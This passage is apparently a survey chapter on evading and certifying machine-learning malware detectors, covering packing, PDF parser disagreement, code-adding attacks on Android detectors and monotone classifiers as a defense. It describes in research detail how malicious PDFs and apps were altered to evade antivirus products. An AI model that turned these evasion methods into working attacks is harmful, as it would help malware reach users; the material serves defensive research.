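The result for Petite shows that packing does not always hide everything. Many packers leave parts of the original file readable, such as headers in the section that holds icons and other resources, and these parts differ between malicious and benign programs. But kkrunchy strips information that the classifier had learned to use. The detector missed two fifths of the malware in the last row's test, which matters most in practice because malware authors often write their own packers.

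*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) found that packing caused more false alarms than missed malware. On files packed with the free tool UPX, a detector based on short byte sequences recognised 95.0% of malware, down from 98.7% before packing. The share of benign files it classified correctly fell from 92.1% to 74.8%.

Aghakhani and colleagues then wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, and trained and tested a detector only on files it had produced. Accuracy was 72.67%, mainly because the benign programs were larger, which affected the size and entropy of the packed files. Removing those two features lowered accuracy to 56.85%, and also selecting the remaining features from a balanced set of encrypted files lowered it to 50%. Since half the test set was malware, these accuracies mean the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 45, 14 and 0 percentage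 points. The last figure is strong evidence of a near-total collision, because the packer was designed to leave nothing else for a classifier to use.

A detector can also be accurate on packed files for reasons unrelated to what the files do. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) made six training mixtures of about 8,800 programs each from the same 2017 collection. Half of every mixture was packed malware, and the packed share of the benign half rose in steps from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. They trained a neural network on each mixture, approximated each network with a small decision tree, and inspected the tree's most important features by hand.

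When none of the benign programs were packed, the top feature was usually a four-character string that Microsoft's compiler leaves in ordinary code. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Once the mixture contained packed benign programs, and even when every program was packed, the network relied mostly on bytes from digital signatures, which publishers use to identify their software. Mohammed and Zhang judged at least 85% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour, and a second type of classifier gave similar results. The percentage is approximate because it depends on manual judgement and on how well the tree matches the network.

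Training a linear detector gives large weights to features that separate the classes. If the separating feature is the absence of a digital signature, a certificate may have a large radius and still be weak evidence of whether the program is harmful.

In *Light up that Droid!* (2025), Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues used several tools to build a collection of more than 95,000 obfuscated Android apps. Obfuscation affected every type of static feature they tested, but some features remained useful, and a detector that used them outperformed earlier detectors. The size of the effect depended on the tool, even for the same technique, so a developer can't use the number of features one tool flips as a limit for all tools.

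### Files that the extractor and the reader interpret differently

A file format's specification can be ambiguous, and the software that opens the files often accepts files that violate it. An extractor that follows the specification, or implements only part of it, may therefore find different content than the user's software does. Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, measured this disagreement for PDF files by looking for JavaScript, which most malicious PDFs in their collection contained.

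They needed a record of what Adobe Reader itself does with a file. By comparing traces of Reader opening different kinds of PDF, they found the points in the program where it runs a script, finishes loading a file or reports an error. They modified Reader at those points to record every script it ran when opening a document. Then they gave 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, to the modified Reader and to four open-source tools. One of these tools, PDFiD, only searches for keywords.

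Version 11 of Reader ran scripts in 4,704 of the files. Carmony and colleagues counted 1,443 of these as malicious because at least 15 antivirus products had flagged them.

| Tool | Files in which it found no JavaScript | Malicious files among them |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 435 | 429 |
| jsunpack-n | 151 | 11 |
| Origami | 514 | 434 |
| PDFiD | 800 | 423 |

On average, the tools missed the JavaScript in 10.1% of all these files but in 22.5% of the malicious ones. The causes of these misses included programming errors, misread rules, unsupported parts of the format and files that the specification doesn't cover. Many of the malicious files seemed to be built to confuse parsers. jsunpack-n did much better on malicious files, apparently because its developers had dealt with many of the known tricks.

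Carmony and colleagues then altered one working malicious PDF to exploit such weaknesses. Before the changes, 30 of 55 antivirus products flagged it. Afterwards, none of 57 did, although Reader still ran the harmful script. PDFrate, which relies on a document's structure and metadata, was harder to evade. Its three models rated the original file 86% to 91% likely to be malicious and the altered one 66% to 82%. But when the researchers placed the altered script inside a harmless tax form, the ratings fell to between 2% and 11%. Two of the three models gave the form a lower rating with the script than without it.

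Parser disagreement can make a guarantee about files false. Suppose a developer concludes from the PDF specification that a certain edit flips at most two features. If the edit also makes the extractor miss a large part of the document, it may flip hundreds, and the verdict can change even though the guarantee was supposed to cover that edit. The certificate for the feature vector is still correct, but the assumed limit on flips per edit is wrong. Deriving the limit from the extractor's actual code, including its bugs, makes the guarantee true, but the limit may then be so high that the certificate covers no edits.

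The obvious remedy is to extract features with Reader itself. Carmony and colleagues tested this with PJScan, a detector that classifies the JavaScript in PDFs.

| Extractor | Malware detected | Benign files flagged | Malicious test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 68.34% | 0.18% | 1,453 |
| Reader 9.5.0 | 96.04% | 0.32% | 1,441 |
| Reader 11.0.08 | 94.02% | 0.20% | 1,021 |

The test sets differ because the researchers left out files that the given version of Reader could not open. They argue that a detector can block such files without inconveniencing anyone. Excluding them also made the training data more uniform, so better extraction may not explain the whole improvement.

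Using Reader also took 3.93 seconds per file on average, compared with 0.05 for libpdfjs, mostly because the system had to restore a clean virtual machine each time. Of the 4,725 files that ran a script in at least one of the two versions of Reader, 349 did so in only one. Most of these files used features that one version did not support. An extractor can therefore match only a particular version of the software. This is practical for a company that controls what its employees install, but not for an email service whose users open files with many different programs.

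### Content that never runs

Static extraction also counts content that has no effect. In 546 of the PDFs, at least one of the open-source tools found JavaScript, but Reader ran none when it opened the file. Carmony and colleagues reopened these files while monitoring Reader's memory and found no sign that it had run a complete statement from any of the scripts. Only ten of the 546 files were malicious.

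As with Drebin, attackers can exploit feature extraction by adding unused content typical of benign programs. Aghakhani and colleagues took malware that their detector had caught and inserted byte sequences common in benign programs, and the modified malware evaded the detector. They also report that another research team misled a commercial detector from Cylance with strings from an online game.

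Each false feature created by unused content counts as an ordinary flip, so the certificate holds as long as the total number of flips stays within the radius. An attacker who adds enough false features can still exceed the radius.

### Unpacking, normalizing and running the program

A developer can try to recover hidden code before extracting features, but this requires recognising packed files, and the usual methods are unreliable. Some tools look for traces of known packers, but Aghakhani and colleagues cite a miss rate of about 30% for PEiD, one of the best-known of these tools. Others measure entropy. *ViPER* (2026) notes that packed or encrypted sections typically have more than 7 bits of entropy per byte, out of a possible 8, but so do harmless installers and compressed archives. Malware can also lower its entropy by inserting suitable bytes, as the Zeus family does.

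Even a combination of methods can miss packed programs. Aghakhani and colleagues used a commercial sandbox, a research tool and several signature scanners, which together labelled 5,752 malicious programs as unpacked. The researchers checked 20 of these by hand and found unpacking routines in 18.

Automatic unpackers usually let the program restore itself and then copy it from memory. This requires the whole original program to be in memory at some point, but the most complex packers restore one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. Other packers stop if they detect a debugger. When unpacking fails, the classifier again receives only the wrapper's features. When an unpacker is used, it is part of feature extraction, so a proof about edits has to cover edits that make it fail.

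Normalization converts files to a standard form before feature extraction, for example by decoding strings or replacing arbitrary class names with uniform ones. If the original and edited files have the same standard form, the edit flips no features, so no certificate is needed for it. But removing details can create new collisions. If some malware families use distinctive class names, a normalizer that replaces all names discards that evidence.

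Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence to keep. Molina-Coronado and colleagues contrast two Android detectors from 2017 and 2018. DroidSieve uses features that obfuscation changes as well as ones it doesn't, on the grounds that the changing ones are informative. RevealDroid's developers argue against relying on permissions, intents or strings. Their detector instead works backwards from calls that load code or look up a function by name to find which functions will run. Molina-Coronado and colleagues doubt many claims of resistance to obfuscation because researchers often tested only one obfuscation tool or did not include obfuscated benign apps. Without those apps, a detector that treats obfuscation itself as a sign of malware would do well in the test.

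Reachability analysis works out which parts of a program can run from its starting points and counts only the features found there. In sample A, it could exclude an interface-library call that the attacker placed in unused code, which would raise the score from 1.4 back to 2.2. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether a given piece of code will ever run. A cautious analysis keeps everything it can't rule out, so an attacker can still get the extra call counted by placing it behind a condition that is never true but hard to analyse. A stricter analysis may discard code that the malware reaches indirectly. If it wrongly excluded sample A's device-ID call, the score would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 without any added features.

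Running the program in a sandbox avoids many of these problems, since packed code has to unpack itself to run. Molina-Coronado and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of two Android detectors in which obfuscation harmed the one that used static features but not the one that used dynamic features. The static detector largely recovered once its training data included obfuscated apps. The gain from running programs was smaller in a test on Windows malware. *MLxPack* (Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) tested seven learning methods on more than 107,000 samples with ten packers, and combining static and dynamic features raised accuracy by about 2% to 3%.

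Sandboxes miss code that doesn't run during the test. The modified Reader found no script in only ten of 1,453 malicious PDFs. Nine of those waited for the user to do something, and the other was malformed. Programs have more ways than PDFs to delay harmful behaviour or check for a sandbox, so their miss rate may differ.

Dynamic features also make certificates harder to interpret. Static extraction always produces the same vector for a given file. In a sandbox, the vector can depend on the time, the network, the installed software and the length of the test. A certificate for one run covers another run only if their vectors differ by no more than the certified radius. To guarantee a verdict on the file, the developer has to limit how much the features can vary between runs, including runs in which the malware is programmed to do nothing.

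## Which feature changes an attacker can produce in a working program

Both the attacker and the defender can find the most damaging change to a feature vector by sorting the possible flips. The attacker still needs a working app with the resulting vector, or with another vector that scores below 0. A certificate only has to cover vectors that some working app can have, so its value depends on which vectors those are.

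### Why feature extraction has no inverse

Feature extraction has no inverse because different apps can share a feature vector and some vectors belong to no working app, so an attacker can't simply convert a chosen vector back into a file. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For example, a search over feature flips may select a vector that has Drebin's feature for using a requested permission but not the one for requesting it. The classifier scores this vector even though no app can produce it.

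Other vectors each correspond to several files, only some of which work. Malware that has lost a permission it depends on may have the same vector as an app that never needed that permission. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) note in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that attacks on vectors penalize large changes instead of checking whether the program still works. A small change can incur little penalty and still break the program.

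Neural networks for images have no inverse either, since many pictures can produce the same internal features. However, they are differentiable, so an attacker can use the gradient of the score to work out how to change each pixel. Drebin's extraction either finds a string or doesn't, so it provides no such gradient. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways around this. An attacker can start from the classifier's weights and look for edits that roughly produce the desired feature changes, or can alter files more or less at random and keep the alterations that help.

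### Four constraints on real edits

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an attack on real files must satisfy, whatever the file type. The last column shows how they met these constraints in their own attack on Android detectors.

| Constraint | What it requires | In the Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available edits | The attacker can make the edits automatically | Only adds code, taken from benign apps |
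| Preserved behaviour | The edited file passes a set of tests that compare it with the original | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The file looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The code comes from real apps, with few new permissions |
| Survival of preprocessing | Automatic cleaning, such as removing unused code, leaves the edited file unchanged | Static analysis can't easily tell that the code never runs |

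The second constraint refers to tests because no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. An edited app that passes all the tests counts as equivalent to the original even if an untested part is broken. The number of successful attacks that researchers report therefore depends on how thorough their tests are.

*DroidBreaker* rejects the last two constraints as strict requirements. An attacker may only need to get past the detector, even if a human analyst would find the file suspicious. Nobody had asked analysts whether apps like those of Pierazzi and colleagues look inconspicuous. The paper also states that no learned malware detector yet includes these cleaning steps, because reliably finding unused code is hard.

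This is the safer view for a certificate. If a developer leaves odd-looking apps out of the guarantee and nobody inspects the apps, the guarantee fails against an attacker who doesn't care how they look. A developer who adds a cleaning step can treat it as part of feature extraction and certify the vector produced after cleaning. The fourth constraint requires the edited file to survive cleaning unchanged, but in this case the attacker only needs the cleaned file to still score below 0.

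### Side-effect features

Even an edit that satisfies all the constraints may change features that the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues write the vector of the edited file as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where z is the original file, x its vector, T the series of edits, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side-effect features.

Sample E is a malicious app with the SEND_SMS permission, the device-ID call and the suspicious URL, which give it a score of 1.6. Adding the common interface-library call should lower the score to 0.8. If the library also needs the READ_CONTACTS permission, the score falls only to 1.4.

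| Edit to sample E | Intended change | Side effect | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.6 |
| Add the library call | −0.8 | None | 0.8 |
| Add the library call, which needs READ_CONTACTS | −0.8 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| Hide the device-ID call with code that uses the library | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Side effects can also help the attacker, as the last row shows. By itself, hiding the device-ID call would leave a score of 0.7, but the code that hides it happens to contain a benign feature, so the app evades the classifier. Side effects depend on how programs fit together and have no systematic connection to the classifier's weights.

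An attacker can aim for a score well below 0 to leave a margin for unfavourable side effects. Real edits can never bring the score lower than the best attack on the vector alone, provided that attack may use every feature change real edits can produce. But if the attacker aims only just below 0, side effects may raise or lower the score.

Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate side effects exactly in advance. According to *DroidBreaker*, this can be done for Drebin if the edits are small, because matching strings is enough to tell which features each edit adds or removes. The attack records these changes in a matrix E with one column per edit, containing 1 for a feature that the edit adds, −1 for one that it removes and 0 otherwise. For a linear classifier, multiplying the weights by E gives the change in score from each edit, including its side effects.

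A defender can use the same matrix, but can't add up the score changes from separate edits, because two edits may require the same added feature. Suppose the library call and the sharing intent filter both need the READ_CONTACTS permission. Alone, the first edit lowers sample E's score by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1. A defender who treated the edits as independent would ignore the second and conclude that the score can't fall below 1.4. But an attacker who makes both edits adds the permission only once, and the score falls to 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.9. If the bias were 1.2 lower, the defender would calculate a worst score of 0.2 and issue a certificate, although the true worst score would be −0.3.

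The defender can be conservative and ignore every side effect that raises the score. This gives a lower limit of 0.3 for sample E at the original bias, which is valid but pessimistic. The attacker doesn't have this problem because they can build the file and check its score.

### When an attack on a vector becomes an attack on a file

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results relating the two kinds of attack. Let Ω be the set of changes that the attacker may make in feature space. Ω must include every feature change that the permitted edits can cause.

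A permitted edit can evade the classifier only if some change δ in Ω brings the score below 0. If an edited file evades the classifier, the difference between its feature vector and the original one is such a change.

Their sufficient condition requires that such a change exists and that, for every change in Ω, the attacker knows valid edits that produce it without side effects. Attackers of image classifiers can meet this condition because they can set each pixel separately, but it is much too demanding for malware. It is also stricter than an attack needs, since a single working file with a score below 0 is enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require more because an attacker may never find that file.

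An attacker who can freely change only some of the features can restrict the search to those. For changes to those features, the flip calculation gives the exact worst case for files as well as for feature vectors.

A certificate rules out evasion by showing that the necessary condition for it fails. Let R be the reachable set, meaning the vectors of all working files the attacker can make from the original, and let S be the set of vectors the certificate covers. If S contains all of R and every vector in S scores at least 0, then no permitted edit evades the classifier.

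The guarantee about files can be false if S leaves out some reachable vectors, as it was for sample A when one edit flipped three features. Including many unreachable vectors only makes the guarantee pessimistic, as it was for sample B when one feature required another. So when a developer isn't sure whether an attacker can produce a certain change, S should include it.

### The experiment with 170,000 Android apps

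Pierazzi and colleagues tested attacks that edit real apps, using 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained Drebin and Sec-SVM on a random 66% of the apps, using 10,000 features, then edited malware from the rest to try to evade the classifiers. A split by date would have been more realistic, but then they couldn't have told whether malware evaded detection because of the attack or because malware had naturally changed over time.

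Limiting the weights reduced detection considerably, even before any attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, Drebin detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their training software for Sec-SVM, which did not converge as well as the standard software they used for Drebin. They also counted detections at a score threshold of 0 rather than at the same false positive rate for both classifiers, so a different bias might narrow the gap.

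The attack targeted only malware that the classifier had detected. It added code fragments from benign apps, each containing at least one feature with a negative weight. To estimate a fragment's side effects, the researchers put it into an almost empty app and extracted the features. They discarded fragments that raised the score overall, added more than one permission, or added any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

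One version of the attack only had to bring the score below 0, while the other had to bring it into the range typical of benign apps. Every app that the software managed to build evaded the classifier.

| Classifier | Target score | Built without tool errors | Evaded, of those built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Just below 0 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | Typical of benign apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below 0 | 80.4% | 100% |
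| Sec-SVM | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The other apps failed because of errors in FlowDroid, a research tool for analysing Android code. The third column shows the evasion rates if each failure counts as an unsuccessful attack. Pierazzi and colleagues regard the errors as bugs that better software would avoid. Failures were more common in the attacks on Sec-SVM, which required adding more features, so the excluded apps may have been harder to alter than the rest.

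Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues give the number of added features for each setting only in a graph, but they state that evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average. Most edited apps stayed within the normal range for benign apps on simple measures of size and complexity, and those that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded Drebin.

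### Why the certificates were still correct

These evasions are consistent with the certificates, because edits that push an app's score below 0 must make more flips than its certificate covers. The experiment shows that attackers can make many more flips in a working app than the certified radius covers, at least by adding features.

*DroidBreaker* reports a rerun of the attack, which allows the two numbers to be compared. The rerun used 100 detected malicious apps from 2018 and the version of the attack that stops just below 0.

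| Average number of features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest that evade the classifier | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Predicted by the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Actually changed by that attack | 20.7 | 26.6 |

A certificate covers one flip fewer than the smallest number that evades the classifier. With only the flips permitted in this test, Drebin's certificates therefore covered almost no flips, and Sec-SVM's covered about five on average. The attack made over 20 more flips than either classifier's certificates covered.

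In this comparison, Sec-SVM's advantage over Drebin shrinks when one code fragment switches on many features. An attacker who chooses each feature change separately must change about six times as many features against Sec-SVM as against Drebin, but the attack that used whole fragments changed only 1.3 times as many. Pierazzi and colleagues had already argued from their own results that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

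### Do side effects hinder attackers?

In the rerun, the attack changed two to four times as many features as predicted. The prediction covered the side effects of the benign code itself but not the additional classes that FlowDroid imported with it. Even so, once the researchers repaired the software, every edited app evaded the classifier.

DroidBreaker's attack makes much smaller edits, such as adding or hiding a single call or web address. It needed to flip no more features than an attack on the feature vectors alone. On average, it altered 8.6 components per app and increased the file size by 0.17%, compared with 913.5 components and 23.87% for the older attack.

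Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, also found in preliminary tests that side effects did not make attacks notably less effective, though they had removed some easily changed features from Drebin's set. One kind of side effect they describe should help the defender, because an attacker who hides a call by having the program look up the function by name while it runs must use other calls that the detector counts as features.

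Side effects did matter in the PDF experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the attack chose its vectors without considering what a working file would look like. The results indicate that side effects mainly hinder attackers who ignore them. A defender shouldn't count on a side effect without proof that every possible edit causes it.

### Whether the edited malware still works

An attack succeeds only if the edited app evades the classifier and still does harm. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their edits to preserve the original behaviour, and checked that the edited apps installed and started on an emulator. *DroidBreaker* reports stricter tests on a physical phone. The researchers ran each original app and its edited version for four minutes and recorded crashes and calls to system functions. An edited app passed if it ran without fatal errors and made every monitored call the original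 had made.

| Attack | Ran without fatal errors | Also made the original's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after the first repair | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after the second repair | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

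The original software built only four of the 100 apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. The paper gives two figures for the repaired version, 32 in its table and 38 in its text. With either figure, most of the apps passed, so the basic finding of Pierazzi and colleagues still holds, but their 100% overestimates the share of edited apps that would still work as malware.

This comparison warrants some caution because it comes from a paper that proposes a competing attack. A failed test also doesn't prove that an edit broke the app. The paper attributes two of DroidBreaker's own four failures to software that couldn't rebuild the apps even without changes, and the other two to gaps in the recording. Similarly, when Li, Cui and colleagues ran an automated test on 100 randomly chosen malicious apps from the Drebin collection, only 80 passed before any attack, and between 65 and 68 passed afterwards.

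*DroidBreaker* also tests an attacker who doesn't know the features or weights and can only submit apps and observe their scores. With at most 40 submissions per app, the attack evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM for 94% to 96% of the malware. The paper estimates that 86% to 88% would evade the classifier and still work. The older AdvDroidZero attack evaded the two classifiers in 84% and 89% of cases on apps from 2018, but in only 31% and 33% on apps from 2020 to 2022. These attacks altered hundreds or thousands of components per app, compared with the 8.6 that DroidBreaker altered when the attacker knew the weights.

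Detection by commercial scanners also fell, from an average of 27% of about 70 scanners for the original malware to 13% for the edited versions. Part of the decrease was unrelated to features, since giving the files a new digital signature alone lowered the share to 22%.

### Training against more changes than attackers can make

A developer who can't list all the side effects can train the classifier against a larger set of changes that ignores side effects. Li, Cui and colleagues justify this with the same reasoning that supports certificates. The worst vector in the larger set is at least as damaging as the worst one that respects the side effects, so a classifier that resists the first also resists the second.

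The argument holds only if the classifier resists the worst vector. PAD combines a neural network that detects malware with a second one that flags unusual vectors, and its training only approximates the worst change. When attackers knew both networks and imitated 30 benign apps, PAD caught 74% of malware from the Drebin collection and 54% from a second one.

Berger and colleagues repeatedly attacked three Android detectors, including Drebin, and added the altered malware to the training data. In some runs the attacks changed only feature vectors, and in others they changed actual apps. Training on altered vectors gave little or no protection against attacks on real apps, and the difference from training on altered apps was as large as 96%. This at first seems to contradict PAD's conclusion. Training on one attack that edits apps sometimes also protected against others.

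The two results are compatible. Berger and colleagues trained the detectors on the particular vectors that an attack had produced, and such training doesn't make a detector resist every vector in a set that contains all real edits. Their attacks on apps also hid calls and strings, so a set that allows only additions would not have contained the resulting vectors.

Allowing for a larger set of changes can also cause more false alarms. On unaltered apps, PAD's false positive rate was 2.36% for the Drebin collection, compared with 0.45% for an ordinary network of the same design. On the second collection, the rates were 8.58% and 2.73%. Li, Cui and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy from training against changes that no working app can have. Their experiment doesn't separate this loss from the one adversarial training usually causes, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms a more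 precise set would avoid.

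## Guarantees that do not limit the size of the change

A certificate for fifteen feature flips does not cover an attacker who makes sixteen, and malware that still works after fifteen harmless additions will usually work after one more. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues give two examples where the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the attack still works. Inserting many instructions that do nothing changes a program a great deal but leaves its malicious function intact, while deleting a single JavaScript tag from a PDF can break the attack.

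The usual defense of a size limit is that it still makes attacks harder, which is true if making more changes takes more effort or leaves more traces. Chen and colleagues found some support for this defense with PDF files, where networks trained for a bounded guarantee were also harder to evade for attackers who ignored the bound. But when software adds the features automatically, as in the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, extra changes make the attack barely any harder.

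The kind of change matters more than its size. Gimenez and colleagues point out that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. A defender can therefore allow changes of any size and restrict their direction instead.

### Features that can only rise

The notation x ≤ x′ means that every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. For yes/no features, x′ has all the features of x and possibly more. A classifier with malware score f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), so raising features never lowers the score.

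Suppose that no permitted edit can lower any feature, and let z₀ be a malicious file that a monotone classifier detects.

1. Each edit leaves every feature unchanged or raises it, so after m edits φ(z₀) ≤ φ(z₁) ≤ … ≤ φ(z_m).
2. Because the classifier is monotone, the score of z_m is at least the score of z₀.
3. The score of z₀ is at least 0, so the score of z_m is too, and the verdict is still malicious.

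The conclusion doesn't depend on m, so the guarantee covers any number of edits. The developer also doesn't need to know how many features one edit can flip. Side-effect features don't invalidate the guarantee as long as they are additions.

For a linear classifier, the score changes by

f(x′) − f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

When features can only increase, the score can't fall if no weight is negative. If some weight is negative, increasing that feature alone lowers the score. A linear classifier is therefore monotone exactly when it has no negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) add in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that the bias must then be negative, because otherwise the classifier would flag every file.

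An ordinary linear classifier can also withstand unlimited additions to particular apps, as it did for sample A, but the developer has to check each app separately. A monotone classifier's guarantee covers all the malware it detects, including future malware.

The guarantee can also be combined with a limit on removals. If the developer sets the six-feature detector's negative weights to zero, sample A still scores 2.2. The two most damaging removals lower this to 0.1, and additions can't lower it. The verdict therefore stays the same after any two removals and any number of additions, whereas the original certificate covered only two flips in total.

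### The cost of ignoring benign evidence

A benign app with the SEND_SMS and READ_CONTACTS permissions, the common interface-library call and the sharing intent filter scores 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 under the original detector, which correctly classifies it as benign. Without negative weights, the last two features add nothing to the score, so it rises to 0.6 and the detector raises a false alarm.

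| App | Original weights | Negative weights set to zero | Same, with the bias lowered to −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign app | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sample A | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Sample B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Sample C | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sample D | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

Lowering the bias removes the false alarm but makes the detector miss sample B, so it catches two of the four malicious samples instead of three.

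Retraining with negative weights forbidden works better than deleting the negative weights from a finished classifier, because the other weights can adapt. Fleshman and colleagues set any negative weight back to zero after each training step, which is the Sec-SVM procedure with a lower limit of 0. Benign training files still influence the bias and the remaining weights.

No training method entirely removes the loss of accuracy caused by requiring a classifier to be monotone. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone classifier that flags the malicious app must also flag the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this conflict affects 32% of Android malware when the detector uses 10,000 Drebin features, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string.

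Two teams measured the cost for linear classifiers by training each one with and without negative weights.

| Task | Measure | Negative weights allowed | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, sequences of six bytes | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam email, 2006 collection | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam email, 2007 collection | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Android malware, Drebin features | F1 | 30.5% | 23.6% |

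The first three rows come from Fleshman and colleagues and the last from Herzog and colleagues. On Windows programs, most of the loss came from missed malware, as the detection rate fell from 98.7% to 88.5%.

Attackers who only added features evaded all four ordinary classifiers every time. They needed at most 41 byte sequences for the Windows programs, seven words for one spam collection and four for the other. They never evaded the constrained versions, as the proof guarantees, so the experiments are useful for measuring the drawbacks of the constraint rather than its security.

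Neural networks need the non-negative weight constraint in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues applied it only to the output layer of an Android detector, the strongest attack still evaded the detector every time, because added features could suppress evidence of malice in earlier layers. *Mal2GCN* (2021), a detector that analyses programs as graphs, became fully robust to added code only when both of its parts had non-negative weights. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started from a fully constrained network and then loosened the constraint to recover accuracy, but the proof no longer applies once the network has negative weights again.

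### A smaller loss with weights computed from text

Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost with a detector called MalSets. Drebin's usual vector has no place for strings that first appear after training, and in their data 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. MalSets works in three steps:

1. A general-purpose language model converts each string into a list of numbers, which a small network reduces to 200 non-negative values.
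2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value that any string in the app produces.
3. A linear classifier with no negative weights adds up the results.

Adding a string can't lower a maximum, so the score never falls. The maximum also stops many weak signs from accumulating, because it counts only the strongest of ten related strings. A sum could count all ten, which would make large benign apps look suspicious.

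MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotone constraint. Under the strongest attack, MalSets stayed at 38.4%, while the unconstrained version fell to 2.3%. Retraining the unconstrained version on correctly labelled attacks raised its score to between 30.3% and 36.7%, depending on how far past the decision boundary the attacker went.

One of their control experiments replaced the maximum with a sum, so each string contributed a fixed non-negative amount and the detector was in effect a linear classifier whose weights are computed from the strings' text. Its F1 score was 36.3%, compared with 23.6% for Drebin without negative weights and 30.5% for ordinary Drebin. The training procedures also differed, so the text-based weights may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that much of the measured performance loss comes from the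 fixed feature list rather than from the ban on negative weights.

### Choosing and recoding the features

The proof also requires that permitted edits can't lower any feature's value. Fleshman and colleagues put non-negative weights on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, and expected no successful evasions from appended content, but 0.6% of the tested files evaded it. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding value, and the network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malware in the training data was smaller on average. Appending a section replaced some of the padding, which removed evidence of malware from the input. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. According to *Mal2GCN*, later studies also evaded this network by appending content.

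Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features with this condition in mind. They assessed 13 categories of yes/no features of Windows programs by the direction in which an attacker could easily change each one. They dropped features that are easy to change both ways, such as contacted IP addresses, and kept those that are hard to change in at least one direction, though some needed recoding.

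| Original information | What attackers can easily do | Recoded feature |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted publisher signed the program | Remove the signature, but not obtain one | 1 if the signature is missing |
| The program loads a library at the start, or later while running | Switch between the two | 1 if it loads the library either way |
| Which packer produced the file | Switch packers | 1 if any packer did |
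| Number of files opened | Open more files | One feature for each power of two, such as "at least 32" |

Incer and colleagues kept about 100,000 of the 200,000 features and trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, with a monotone constraint. They trained on earlier scans and tested on later ones. Averaged over five dates between 2013 and 2014, the detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. Ordinary boosted trees with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The difference of about 13 percentage points includes the effects of both the constraint and dropping half the features.

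Combining an ordinary classifier with a monotone one, and flagging a program if either flags it, recovered most of the loss. One such pair detected 73% of malware at about 1% false positives. The monotone classifier alone detected 56%, and no permitted edit can undo those detections. An attacker can still evade detection for the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier caught. Both classifiers' false positives count toward the same limit, so the monotone one has to flag fewer programs than it could alone.

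The guarantee covers changes of any size, but it depends on judgements about effort. Incer and colleagues count an edit as permitted if it takes little effort and is unlikely to break the malware, and they aim to make attacks unprofitable rather than impossible. They considered it infeasible for a malware author to get a trusted signature, but Microsoft describes malware families whose authors obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses. Incer and colleagues accepted signatures only from well-known publishers that had never signed malware in their data. This makes an accepted signature harder to get, but an attacker could still use a stolen key.

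Microsoft put monotone logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, into its Defender antivirus in late 2018. These classifiers ignore signatures and all other benign evidence. They detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other classifier caught. Microsoft uses another learned model to combine the outputs of all its classifiers. Unlike the either-or rule, such a model could let an ordinary classifier outweigh a monotone one, so the proof doesn't automatically extend to the final verdict.

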